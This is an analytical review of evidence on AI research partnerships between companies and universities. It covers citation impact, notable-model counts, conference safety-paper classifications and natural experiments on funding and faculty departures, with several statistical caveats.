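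In AI, the first author usually did most of the work and the last author usually supervised it. Liang and colleagues used this to divide the mixed papers into four groups. Papers with company researchers in both positions were the most likely to be highly cited, and looked much like papers by industry teams. Papers with academics in both positions had fewer citations and more unusual combinations of ideas, much like papers by academic teams. (Anyone with affiliations in both sectors counted as an academic.)

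This is evidence against the simplest version of the capability argument, in which each side supplies what the other lacks. If partnerships usually worked that way, teams should show the strengths of both sectors whoever led them. Liang and colleagues conclude that leaders bring their own research culture, and suggest that academics who lead such teams may gain little from the company partner. That suggestion seems too strong without a test of what those academics would have published alone, and citations may miss gains such as a better-trained student.

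Yamauchi and Katsurai found that academics were first authors on about 80% of the joint papers at the two conferences they studied in most years after 2012. The first author's affiliation is only a rough guide to who ran the project, however, because a student who does the work during a company internship may still list the university.

### Novelty and range

A paper can be influential without being original, and the sectors differ in how unusual their work looks. To measure this, Liang and colleagues compared how often each pair of journals or conferences cited in a paper occurs with how often it would occur by chance. A paper counts as atypical if its rarest pairs are very rare. One of their examples is a paper that applies Bayesian statistics and neural networks to chest X-rays and cites publications that are seldom cited together.

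In 2020, the median novelty score of academic teams was 2.8 times that of industry teams. With all the controls, academic teams scored 9.5, mixed teams 2.0 and industry teams −11.5, where higher numbers mean more novelty. (The text describes mixed teams as the most novel before the controls, but the table gives them 5.1, about half the academic teams' 10.5.) Liang and colleagues write that collaborations behave much like industry teams, but on this measure mixed teams are closer to academic ones.

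Industry teams did better on another measure, "disruption", averaging 42% higher than academic teams. A paper scores high on disruption when later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. A new model design that makes older ones obsolete would score well, which fits what companies tend to publish. Both measures rely entirely on reference lists, though, so a paper can score as novel by citing an odd mixture of journals and still contain nothing new. Liang and colleagues warn that the measures may not capture novelty or disruption in the everyday sense.

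Companies also publish on a narrower range of subjects. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers involving a company and 1,000 without one, and the company papers were less varied in topic on every measure they tried. Company papers dealt more with online advertising, recommendation systems and hardware for deep learning (the method behind most current AI), and less with health and with ethical and legal questions. Some of the universities closest to companies, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, also covered a comparatively narrow range of topics, although the estimates for individual universities were very uncertain.

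Companies did not necessarily narrow those universities' research, since universities that already specialised in deep learning would have been the obvious partners for companies that wanted it. Joint papers also don't seem to have very distinctive content. Yamauchi and Katsurai trained a language model to tell the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers with no company involved, and it was right 61% of the time on a test where guessing would be right about half the time.

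### Papers that companies pay for

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for sponsored papers that affiliation counts miss. They used a database of acknowledgments to find the funders named in papers from ten leading AI conferences, then identified which funders were companies.

Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, but the share fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies were moving away from conferences, since Meta and OpenAI released the reports on their LLaMA and GPT-4 models outside them. All these shares are minimums, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and donated computing time or model access may never appear as funding.

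Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers that named no funder. These percentages need care. They match each group's h5-index (the h-index applied to five years of papers) divided by its number of papers:

| Funding | Papers | h5-index | h5-index ÷ papers | Median citations |
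| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 4,801 | 570 | 12% | 86 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 893 | 4% | 44 |
| None named | 19,820 | 380 | 2% | 10 |

An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, compared with 893 for a publicly funded paper and 380 for an unfunded one.

The ratio also favours small groups. Suppose four identical groups each have 1,000 papers, of which 100 have at least 100 citations and 50 have at least 200. Each group has an h-index of 100, so its "highly cited" rate is 10%. If the groups are combined, 200 of the 4,000 papers have at least 200 citations, so the h-index is 200 and the rate falls to 5%, although no paper's citation count has changed.

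The medians don't have this fault, and by that measure company-funded papers still lead publicly funded ones by about two to one, a substantial gap but smaller than the threefold difference between 12% and 4%. Funding type also predicts any one paper's citations very poorly. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the share of variation is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

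Their other main findings are that company-funded papers tend to cite each other and recent work. They gave each other a share of their citations about two percentage points higher than the average across the three funding types. The margin was even larger for publicly funded and unfunded papers citing their own kind, so this is weak evidence that company money makes research especially insular. Liang and colleagues sorted papers by affiliation instead, and found that industry teams cited their own sector more heavily than academic teams did. Both results can be true, since a grant to a professor doesn't necessarily change which papers the professor reads.

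Company-funded papers cited only slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.8 years, compared with 4.9 for publicly funded papers and just over 5 for papers with no named funder. A gap of about three months could easily come from companies funding faster-moving topics.

### Who builds the notable models

Citations measure attention. Lists of important models come closer to measuring capability, because a model usually gets onto such a list by doing something that earlier models did less well or couldn't do at all.

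Liang and colleagues used a list of 173 notable language and vision models. A model qualified if it had 1,000 citations, was widely accepted among researchers, set a performance record when it came out, or was used in large projects. Academics still produced most of the leading models around 2012, but in 2022 industry teams produced 25 and academic teams produced 2.

The gap has since widened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, as it stood in February 2026. These are its figures for models released in 2025:

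| Who built the model | Models | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 87 | 91.6% |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Academia | 1 | 1.1% |
| Other | 2 | 2.1% |

Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, so the record covers only prominent ones. Epoch AI counts a model as a collaboration only if at least 30% of the authors come from each sector, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). A model with 100 authors, 20 of them at universities, therefore counts as an industry model. In the preprint studies, one university author would have been enough for the same team to count as mixed.

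The 5% figure for models and the 17% to 28% figure for preprints follow rules too different to show whether partnerships become less common at the frontier. Large teams make this problem worse, because each extra company engineer raises the number of academics needed to reach 30%.

The list can also omit a partnership completely. If a company trains a model using a method that it paid a university group to invent, and the paper lists only company staff as authors, Epoch AI will record an industry model. The same happens if the company hired the students who invented the method. Several foundations of current AI came out of universities, including ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures used to train many early deep learning models, but a list of finished models records only who did the final, most expensive step.

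### From influence to capability

Taken at face value, these records fit the claim that companies add something to capability research. Papers with company involvement get more citations, and companies build nearly all the leading models. The evidence that *partnerships* add something is much weaker, because a company can achieve both with its own staff. The best evidence for partnerships is the mixed teams' remaining lead over industry teams in the citation model, 0.156 against 0.014.

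Even that lead is measured in citations, which don't track capability very closely. Researchers cite a software library because they used it, a dataset because they tested on it, and a famous laboratory's paper partly because others do. None of these studies separates safety papers from capability papers, so a widely cited paper on a model's dangers counts as influence just as much as the paper that introduced the model. An advance that a company keeps secret gets no citations, so as companies publish less about their best models, citation counts will increasingly miss the most capable work.

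The timing doesn't support the causal claim much either. Between 2021 and 2025, AI models improved enormously while the mixed share of preprints stayed roughly the same. Supporters could reply, perhaps rightly, that the number of mixed papers tripled or that a few partnerships matter far more than the rest. But rapid growth in computing power would have produced better models with or without joint papers, and publication counts can't separate the two effects.

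A more convincing study would follow academics before and after they gained a company partner and compare them with equally promising academics who narrowly missed getting one.

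## Publication records on safety and robustness

The citation studies didn't separate safety papers from capability papers, but several groups have counted safety papers and looked at who wrote them. All of these counts show that safety research has grown quickly, and companies take part in a good deal of it. It is much harder to find out how much of it companies and universities do together.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

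A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) have accepted since 2019. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and put 2,328 papers (4.2%) under safety rather than general capabilities, reliability or fairness.

| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety's share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
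| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

Safety papers increased 111-fold from 2019 to 2026, while all other papers increased about fourfold, so safety's share of papers grew.

Partnerships probably weren't the main reason safety's share rose about ninefold between 2021 and 2025, because Maganur and Kejriwal found no clear trend in the mixed share of AI preprints over that period. Partnerships could have turned towards safety without becoming more common, but these figures can't show whether they did. The biggest jump came in 2024, and a simpler explanation is that chatbots gave many academics something new to study. Some of the rise may also be a change in vocabulary, since authors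 now have more reason to use the word "safety" in an abstract.

These are the largest topics among the safety papers:

| Topic | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting deliberately altered inputs) | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
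| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check) | 164 |
| Eleven other topics | 267 |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But the 298 papers must leave out much of the robustness research at these conferences. The classifier labeled only nine papers on any topic as safety in 2019, when many researchers were already studying attacks on image classifiers. It must have put most of that work in other classes, probably reliability or general capabilities. A study of partnerships and robustness would therefore need its own count of robustness papers.

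Conference counts also miss preprints, workshop papers and reports, which make up much of the safety literature. Control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, has only nine papers in the dataset. Companies often publish safety work on their own websites, so the conference record may understate both the safety work they do alone and the work they do with universities.

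### Company names on safety papers

To find out who was responsible for the safety papers, the group behind the classification searched the full text of about 2,300 of them for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The group then used a language model to check whether each name was an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention, and to identify the organisation that had led the work. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to an organisation, programme or funder on the list.

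Google DeepMind had authors on 107 papers but led only 42 of them. Other groups led the remaining 65, about three in five. OpenAI had authors on 74 papers and Anthropic on 51. The classification doesn't include how many of these the two companies led, but neither led more than Google DeepMind, which ranked third by number of papers led. Other groups therefore led at least 32 of OpenAI's papers and at least nine of Anthropic's.

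Some of this joint work surely involves universities, but a paper that Google DeepMind joined and didn't lead could also have come from a nonprofit or another company. The organisation that led the most papers, with 48, was MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with experienced mentors. If a PhD student spends a summer at MATS with a mentor from Google DeepMind, the paper might list the student's university and Google DeepMind, and the classifier would still count MATS as the lead. The listed affiliations would then include both academia and industry, although no university had agreed to a partnership.

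The gap between 42 and 107 also misses joint papers led by companies, because a paper that Google DeepMind led may have university co-authors. The classifier was also designed to be lax in crediting noncompany organisations. It sometimes named Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, as the leader of papers that Mila's members had only co-written or mentored, but it didn't do the same for companies. The number of company-university papers among the 107 could be anywhere from a handful to nearly all.

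The listed organisations account for a shrinking share of safety papers. In 2019 they had a part in five of the nine. In 2026 they had a part in 150 of the 954 whose text was available, or 16%. (The group estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, which would bring the figure to about 17%.)

The 804 papers with no listed organisation or funder may include some that universities wrote with companies, so the count doesn't show that universities now do most safety research without them. The list is of *safety* organisations, and many companies that publish safety work wouldn't obviously belong on it. In ETO's tables for 2019 to 2024, IBM has 241 safety articles, Tencent 162 and the engineering company Bosch 93. A paper by a university and Bosch on self-driving cars could easily be among the 804.

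Some evidence on who works with whom comes from a much smaller sample of 200 well-known safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which a group of social science PhD students picked by hand. They mapped the papers' 1,815 authors and 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities were more central to the network. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, yet they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to connect otherwise separate groups. Most of them had moved between sectors in mid-career.

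The students also measured whether institutions mainly worked with others of their own type. Their measure is 0 if type makes no difference and 1 if institutions work only with their own type. The result was 0.087. This is a better test for a barrier between companies and universities than Maganur and Kejriwal's index, because it excludes collaborations within a single institution. By this test, there is hardly any barrier in safety research. But the sample consists of papers that people in the field already consider important, and critics noted that it omitted many papers from fellowship programmes. A count of ordinary safety papers could look different.

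### Safety's share of company and university papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared corporate and academic research on generative AI. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research papers. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

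To find safety papers, Strauss, Moure and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "robustness", which left about half of the papers. They then used a language model to filter out about two thirds of those, leaving 1,178. Their definition of safety is broad, covering privacy, bias, policy and the effects of products already on the market, as well as alignment and testing. In the journal version (2026), they call the same 1,178 works "risk and reliability papers", which may be a better name.

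With fractional counting, the figures are as follows:

| | Six universities | Five companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety papers | 438 | 255 |
| Other generative AI papers | 3,140 | 1,272 |
| Total | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Safety share | 12% | 17% |

The middle row needs a warning. Strauss and colleagues label it as all generative AI papers, but it leaves out the safety papers. The whole counts make this clear: their two "all" figures, 6,104 and 2,157, add up to 8,261, exactly 1,178 short of 9,439. Anyone who takes the label literally will get safety shares of 14% and 20%. (The paper's text gives the correct shares as 12% and 16%, but 255 out of 1,527 is 16.7%.)

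The companies published proportionally more safety research than the universities, but the difference isn't large. If 12% of the companies' papers had been about safety, as at the universities, they would have had about 187 safety papers instead of 255. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both publish a lot about safety, together have 126 papers in the data. If two thirds of those were safety papers, the other three companies would have the same 12% share as the universities.

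A more serious problem is that companies choose what to publish. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* looked at 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, and used a language model to judge from the titles which were about safety. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. One commenter replied that none of these companies publishes most of its work on language-model capability, though many still publish safety work. Another pointed out that the count had missed some of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate website.

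Suppose a company runs 100 projects, 10 on safety and 90 on capability, and publishes nine of the safety projects and half of the capability ones. Safety then makes up 17% of its 54 papers but 10% of its projects. Universities have less reason to withhold capability results, so the safety share of their papers is probably closer to the safety share of their work. Companies' selective publication could explain the entire gap between 12% and 17%.

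### How often the two sectors share papers

Strauss and colleagues discuss partnerships only in a footnote, where they report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups but give no number. That fits what Maganur and Kejriwal found for AI preprints in general.

The published totals don't show how many safety papers the universities and companies wrote together. By whole counting, the universities have 795 safety papers and the companies have 383, which adds up to exactly 1,178. If these were all different papers, the two groups would not have shared a single safety paper in five years, which is hard to believe when they include Stanford and Google. Either each shared paper was counted for only one group, or the total counts shared papers twice.

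Comparing whole and fractional counts gives a rough idea of how much outsiders contributed. The companies' 383 safety papers count as 255 under fractional counting, so people elsewhere had 33% of the credit.

| | Whole count | Fractional count | Outsiders' share of credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies, safety | 383 | 255 | 33% |
| Companies, other | 2,157 | 1,272 | 41% |
| Universities, safety | 795 | 438 | 45% |
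| Universities, other | 6,104 | 3,140 | 49% |

If anything, the companies seem to do their safety research with slightly less outside help than their other research. This is weak evidence, because the outside authors could be at other companies, nonprofits or any university in the world. Outside authors may also be recorded less well for papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, and those two companies publish a lot of safety work. But the figures don't suggest that companies collaborate most on safety.

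Strauss and colleagues also missed some links between industry and academia because they gave each author a single affiliation. A professor with a second post at Google counts as belonging to one or the other, so a dual appointment can't by itself make a paper count as mixed, although people with these appointments are among the closest links between the sectors.

### The subjects that companies leave to universities

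Company safety research concentrates on what happens before a model's release, mainly alignment and testing, according to Strauss and colleagues. Research on ethics and bias, which used to get more attention from companies, now comes mostly from universities. They also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to particular risks and uses. These are fractional counts, rounded to whole papers:

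| Subject | Universities | Companies | University papers per company paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
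| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

Overall, the universities wrote 2.3 papers for every company paper. The ratio was nearly seven to one on misinformation, but barely above one to one on invented facts and coding errors. This roughly fits Askell and colleagues' argument about incentives, since the victims of phishing emails are mostly not customers of the company that makes the chatbot.

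The counts are small, and keyword searches are a crude way to find research on a risk. Only 26% of the medical papers also counted as safety papers, so most were presumably about using AI in medicine. The main classification allowed only one label per paper, so it put several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, under alignment. Sycophancy is a problem in products people already use, so the split between research before and after release is less clear than the labels suggest.

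Universities don't study products in use much either. Only 6% of their papers touched on any of these subjects, compared with 4% of the companies' papers. Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to rate the papers on testing, and only 15% to 35% were rated as dealing seriously with problems after release, with little difference between the sectors. They attribute the neglect to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic risk. For universities, a lack of data is probably at least as important, because only the companies have records of what their users do. A partnership that gave academics those records could therefore allow research that universities can't do alone.

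*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) examined "responsible AI", which centres on the ethical and social effects of the technology, and found that leading companies published proportionally less of it than universities did from 2010 to 2022. This doesn't contradict the 17% and 12% figures, because a company that publishes many papers on alignment and few on discrimination will have a high safety share and a low responsible-AI share. Credible figures can therefore be cited both for the claim that companies care more about safety than universities do and for the claim that they care less.

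### Earlier conference papers

An older study of NeurIPS, ICML and the computer vision conference CVPR found little difference between academic and industry papers in how often they used "social impact" terms. The study covered 10,772 papers from 2015 to 2019, and the terms were safety, fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy, anonymity, security, and words beginning with "ethic" or "explainab". The share of papers with such terms rose by 3.3 percentage points a year. The academic and industry shares differed by 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

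Plausible differences range from −0.3 to 5.6 points, so a modest gap could still have existed. The search also counted mentions, so a paper on faster image recognition would qualify if it listed airport security as a possible use. Some of the academic papers acknowledged company support, so the two groups weren't completely separate. The result is still useful as historical evidence that companies didn't obviously avoid these subjects in their conference papers before the current generation of chatbots.

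The study compared 6,802 academic papers with 731 industry papers. It reported no separate result for papers by mixed academic and industry teams, although its figures imply that it had about 2,200 of them, three times as many as from industry alone.

### Why the totals differ so much

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives the largest total, estimating that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. That is almost 20 times as many as the conference classification found, but only about 2% of all AI research, a smaller share than in either of the other two recent counts.

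| Source | Where it looked | What it leaves out of safety | Safety papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 classification | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Fairness, truthfulness, general reliability | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, 2020–2025 | Very little | 1,178 | 12.5% |
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Most work on privacy and policy | About 45,000 | About 2% |

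ETO counts research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions". It includes work on alignment, bias, explainability, and robustness to noise, unfamiliar data and attackers. It usually excludes work on privacy and public policy, as well as papers that mainly report a better benchmark score.

ETO would probably count a paper on helping a car recognise road signs in snow as safety research. The conference classification would be more likely to call it reliability, and Strauss and colleagues would probably have missed it because they searched for language models and other generative systems. Strauss and colleagues would count a paper on chatbots that leak personal data, but ETO usually would not. All three would probably include a paper on language models that deceive their developers.

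The share also depends on the denominator. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO's database holds over two million AI articles, many of which apply existing methods to crops, factories or medical scans. Few people writing such papers have reason to discuss safety. Strauss and colleagues looked only at leading institutions working on the technology that worries people most, so their much higher share isn't surprising.

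At the three conferences, safety's share of papers rose from 0.7% in 2020 to 8.3% in 2026. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, puts safety at 2% of all AI research, and the estimate for 2018 to 2023 is also 2%. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled in each period, but AI research as a whole grew too. Part of the difference is timing, since the conference share began to rise sharply only in 2024, after both periods had ended. Even so, safety may be gaining on the rest of AI research quickly at the top conferences and only slowly elsewhere.

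ETO's releases can't be reliably compared with each other, though. About 30% of the 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500, had American authors. The newer tables, for 2019 to 2024, show only 11,829 American articles. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the American total, because annual output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO probably changed its data or its way of identifying countries between the releases.

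The newer tables put a rough limit on the role of large companies. The American articles are 21% of the total, so the total must be around 56,000. The ten companies with the most safety articles have 1,787 between them, or fewer if articles by two companies are counted twice. Partnerships between universities and these companies therefore can't account for much more than 3% of the articles. Missing affiliations could raise that figure somewhat, and companies have a larger share of highly cited articles, but most safety research, broadly defined, involves no large company.

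### The missing comparison

No study appears to report separately how much of the work by teams that mix industry and academic researchers is about safety. This is odd, because researchers have already used the same kind of data to show that these teams write the most cited papers.

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* found that industry authors appeared on 20% to 23% of papers at responsible-AI conferences, compared with 29% to 37% at conventional AI conferences. Of 851 papers at the responsible-AI conferences, 160 had an industry author and 802 had an academic one, so at least 111 had both. That is at least 69% of the papers with an industry author, not far from the 74% to 78% that Maganur and Kejriwal found for AI preprints in general. Companies therefore seem to involve academics in responsible-AI research about as often as they do in AI research generally.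 However, the paper left mixed teams out of its analysis of topics.

Anyone with some programming skill could make the comparison with open data. ETO's *Documentation* describes a free dataset, updated monthly, that marks whether each work in OpenAlex is about AI and, if so, whether it is about safety. OpenAlex lists the authors' institutions. A researcher could join the two, sort AI papers into academic, company and mixed groups, and calculate the share of each group that is about safety.

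The 2026 conference classification uses a narrower definition and also has open data. Its affiliation data cover only the safety papers, so someone would still have to find affiliations for the other 53,466 papers. Yamauchi and Katsurai have already shown how to extract affiliations from conference papers on a large scale.

Suppose the results looked like this (the numbers are invented):

| Team | AI papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
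| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academic | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Company | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Mixed | 2,000 | 130 | 6.5% |

Safety research makes up 6.5% of mixed teams' publications, exactly halfway between 5% for academics and 8% for companies, so both supporters and critics of partnerships could cite the figure. It is what we would see if each side chose the subject half the time and partnership itself made no difference. A share above 8% would be much stronger evidence that partnership increases safety research. Even then, the company figure might be misleading, because companies can withhold their own capability research more easily than research they have agreed to publish with a university.

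Labeling errors could also create a difference where none exists. Suppose 2% of papers in every group are really about safety, and a classifier finds 80% of them. In a group of 10,000 papers, it correctly marks 160. If it also wrongly marks 0.5% of the other 9,800, the total is 209. If mixed teams write more about factories and vehicles, and the classifier therefore wrongly marks 1% of their non-safety papers, their total is 258. Mixed teams would then appear to publish 23% more safety papers. Checking a few hundred papers by hand in each group would help catch this.

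The study would also need to get Anthropic's papers from another source, because OpenAlex had none when Strauss and colleagues used it. It would need a separate label for robustness, since ETO's marker combines robustness with other topics. It would also help to compare papers from the same year and subfield, because mixed teams may be common in subjects where safety research is rare.

Comparing papers that the same academics wrote with and without company co-authors would be better still. If a professor writes about safety in 10% of papers with company co-authors and 20% of the rest, the professor's general interest in safety can't explain the difference. But the professor might take safety projects to other partners, so the figures still wouldn't show what the professor would have written without the partnership.

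## Natural experiments and evidence from other fields

Assigning company partners by lottery is the surest way to find out what academics would have done without them. In the earlier example of 100 academics, companies picked 40 of the 50 prolific ones. A lottery would put about 25 prolific academics in each group, with and without partners, and the two groups would then publish about the same amount unless partnership made a difference. The investigator wouldn't need to know who was prolific or who was about to start working on safety.

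A natural experiment, such as a sudden budget cut, roughly approximates random assignment. The closer the event was to random, the more the result can be trusted.

### An ideal trial

An ideal trial would take 200 academic groups that want a company partner and that the company is willing to accept, then use a lottery to offer partnerships to 100 of them and leave the other 100 without. It would compare all the groups that got an offer with all those that didn't, even if 20 groups declined, because those that decline may be the ones most worried about AI. If the groups with offers wrote an average of 0.4 more safety papers a year and 80% of them accepted, the partnership added about 0.5 papers a year per accepting group, assuming that an offer has no effect on a group that declines it.

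Money, computing power, model access and joint work with company staff could have quite different effects, so it would help to run a separate lottery for each. Each lottery should select whole groups instead of individuals, because colleagues share computers and ideas.

People who don't know which groups won would sort all the papers into safety, capability, both or neither. The investigator would also keep a list of the projects each group started, to catch results that a sponsor delayed or blocked, and would track where the students went.

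The trial would have to be fairly large. If each group writes one safety paper a year, 100 groups without a partner will write about 300 in three years, and a 20% improvement would mean 60 more from 100 groups with one. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 25 papers between two sets of that size, so a gap of 60 would stand out. With 33 groups on each side, the improvement would be 20 papers and the typical chance gap 14, so the improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. Output varies more among real groups than this calculation assumes, so even 100 a side might not be enough.

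### Scientists who made the same discovery

Sometimes two teams make the same discovery at about the same time, and only one has a company partner. Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis (2019), in *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, treated 33 such discoveries as small natural experiments. In September 2003, for example, the journal *Cell* published two papers on how HIV leaves an infected cell. One was by academics at Harvard Medical School and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, and the other was by academics in Utah and Heidelberg with Myriad Pharmaceuticals. Both teams could then follow up the same finding, so neither had the advantage of a more promising topic.

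The researchers found these pairs by looking for papers that later authors regularly cited side by side. This gave them 72 papers from 1996 to 2008, mostly in the life sciences. Each paper had an academic as its main author, and the researchers counted how many of that academic's later papers cited the discovery.

Academics with a company partner wrote 37% more of these follow-on papers, or about eight more on an average of 21. The gap was about 50% when papers were weighted by citations. These academics also appeared to produce 99% fewer follow-on patents, which would fit with the company handling the commercial side. But patents were rare in the sample, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in a simpler test of whether the academic had obtained any patent.

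The raw figures are much less striking. The academics with company partners were ahead in about 59% of cases, and they wrote about 8% more follow-on papers, although they had written 15% fewer papers before the discovery. The 37% comes from a statistical model that includes eight control variables as well as the 33 discoveries, which is a lot for a sample of 72 papers. A version with fewer controls gave similar results, which makes the estimate somewhat more credible.

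Matching on the discovery removes differences in topic, but the academics still chose their partners. Bikard and colleagues checked whether companies had picked the more productive scientists, and found that if anything they had picked slightly less productive ones. The academics with partners also didn't publish less on other subjects. A company could still have picked people who were about to concentrate on that line of work, and past publications wouldn't reveal this.

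Some secondary results may matter more for AI. In a larger sample of 1,151 papers by academics, company grants had no significant effect on follow-on research, so the gain seems to come from working with company scientists rather than from the money. The gain came entirely from discoveries with high commercial potential, meaning those that more patents later cited, on which academics with partners wrote 54% more follow-on papers. The estimate for other discoveries was negative but not significant. Academics who worked with established companies wrote 67% more follow-on papers, while those who worked with startups showed no clear gain.

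If the same holds in AI, partnerships will help academics most with safety problems whose solutions sell, as Askell and colleagues' argument about incentives also implies. But this result is only suggestive, because splitting 33 discoveries in half leaves about 16 in each group.

Bikard and colleagues didn't record what the follow-on papers were for, so they can't say whether partnership shifts research towards or away from preventing harm. Their sample contains only partnerships that had already published an important paper, so it excludes any in which the company blocked publication from the start.

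### Researchers who lost public money

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when American academics lose federal funding and some of them turn to private money. It identifies 61 federal research programmes whose budgets fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. Such temporary cuts are more likely to come from politics than from a field running out of ideas. The paper compares about 1,300 people who had relied on these programmes with 16,700 who relied on programmes without large cuts, using data from 22 universities from 2001 to 2017.

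| Outcome | Change after the cut |
| --- | --- |
| Federal funding | −28% |
| Total funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that usually have some | +29% |
| Publications | −15% |
| Publications in basic science | −26% |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech startup | About −80% |

It is tempting to blame company money for the lost publications, but these researchers mostly just had less money. On average, 80% of a researcher's funding was federal and 13% private. For every $100 of funding, a 28% fall in the federal part is a loss of about $22, and a 29% rise in the private part is a gain of about $4. (The private part also includes some money from nonprofits.)

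The patents are better evidence that the source of money matters, because a shortage of money alone should reduce the number of patents. When a company owned a patent, it was also funding the research over 40% of the time, compared with the 1.6% expected if companies and researchers were matched at random. Babina and colleagues conclude that private funders claim more of the results for themselves.

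The publication figure is less reliable than the others. It loses statistical significance if people in the same department or field tend to have good and bad years together, though the fall in basic science remains significant. It also covers only biomedical journals, so an AI researcher's conference papers wouldn't be counted. Babina and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone moved into or out of safety research.

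Public and company money may also affect each other. In 2004 the US government cut the defence research agency DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, citing the growth of corporate funding as one reason. If partnerships encourage governments to withdraw funding, part of the company money only replaces public money.

### Academics who leave for industry

Partnerships can also end with the company hiring the academic. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, identified 211 AI professors at North American universities who joined or founded companies between 2004 and 2018. These "departures" include 70 professors who kept a university post.

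They then counted the AI startups founded by people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018, and found 432 startups with 504 founders. Their model compares each university with itself over time and accounts for changes that affected all universities in a given year. When the share of tenured AI professors leaving rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the number of graduates who founded AI startups four to six years later fell by nearly 5%. Early-stage funding for graduates' AI startups fell by about 20%, or $1.66 million.

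Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. This fits Gofman and Jin's explanation that students who arrive after a professor has left never learn what the professor knew. If professors were instead taking their best students with them, the departures closest to graduation should have the largest effect. Startups in other areas of information technology didn't decline, which is evidence against a general problem at the affected universities. But professors choose when to leave, so their departures are less like random assignment than a budget cut is.

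The number of startup founders is a poor measure of the effect on safety research. Someone worried about capability might even welcome fewer AI startups, although the professors who left were presumably building AI for their new employers. A drop in the number of students going into safety would matter most here, but Gofman and Jin didn't measure that.

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to American employment records for 42,000 AI researchers and compared academics who moved to industry with similar academics who moved to another academic job. This removes some of the selection effect, since both groups were willing to change jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry published about 65% fewer papers and obtained about 530% more patents relative to the comparison group, though the patent increase was from a low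 starting point. Their pay was 63% higher.

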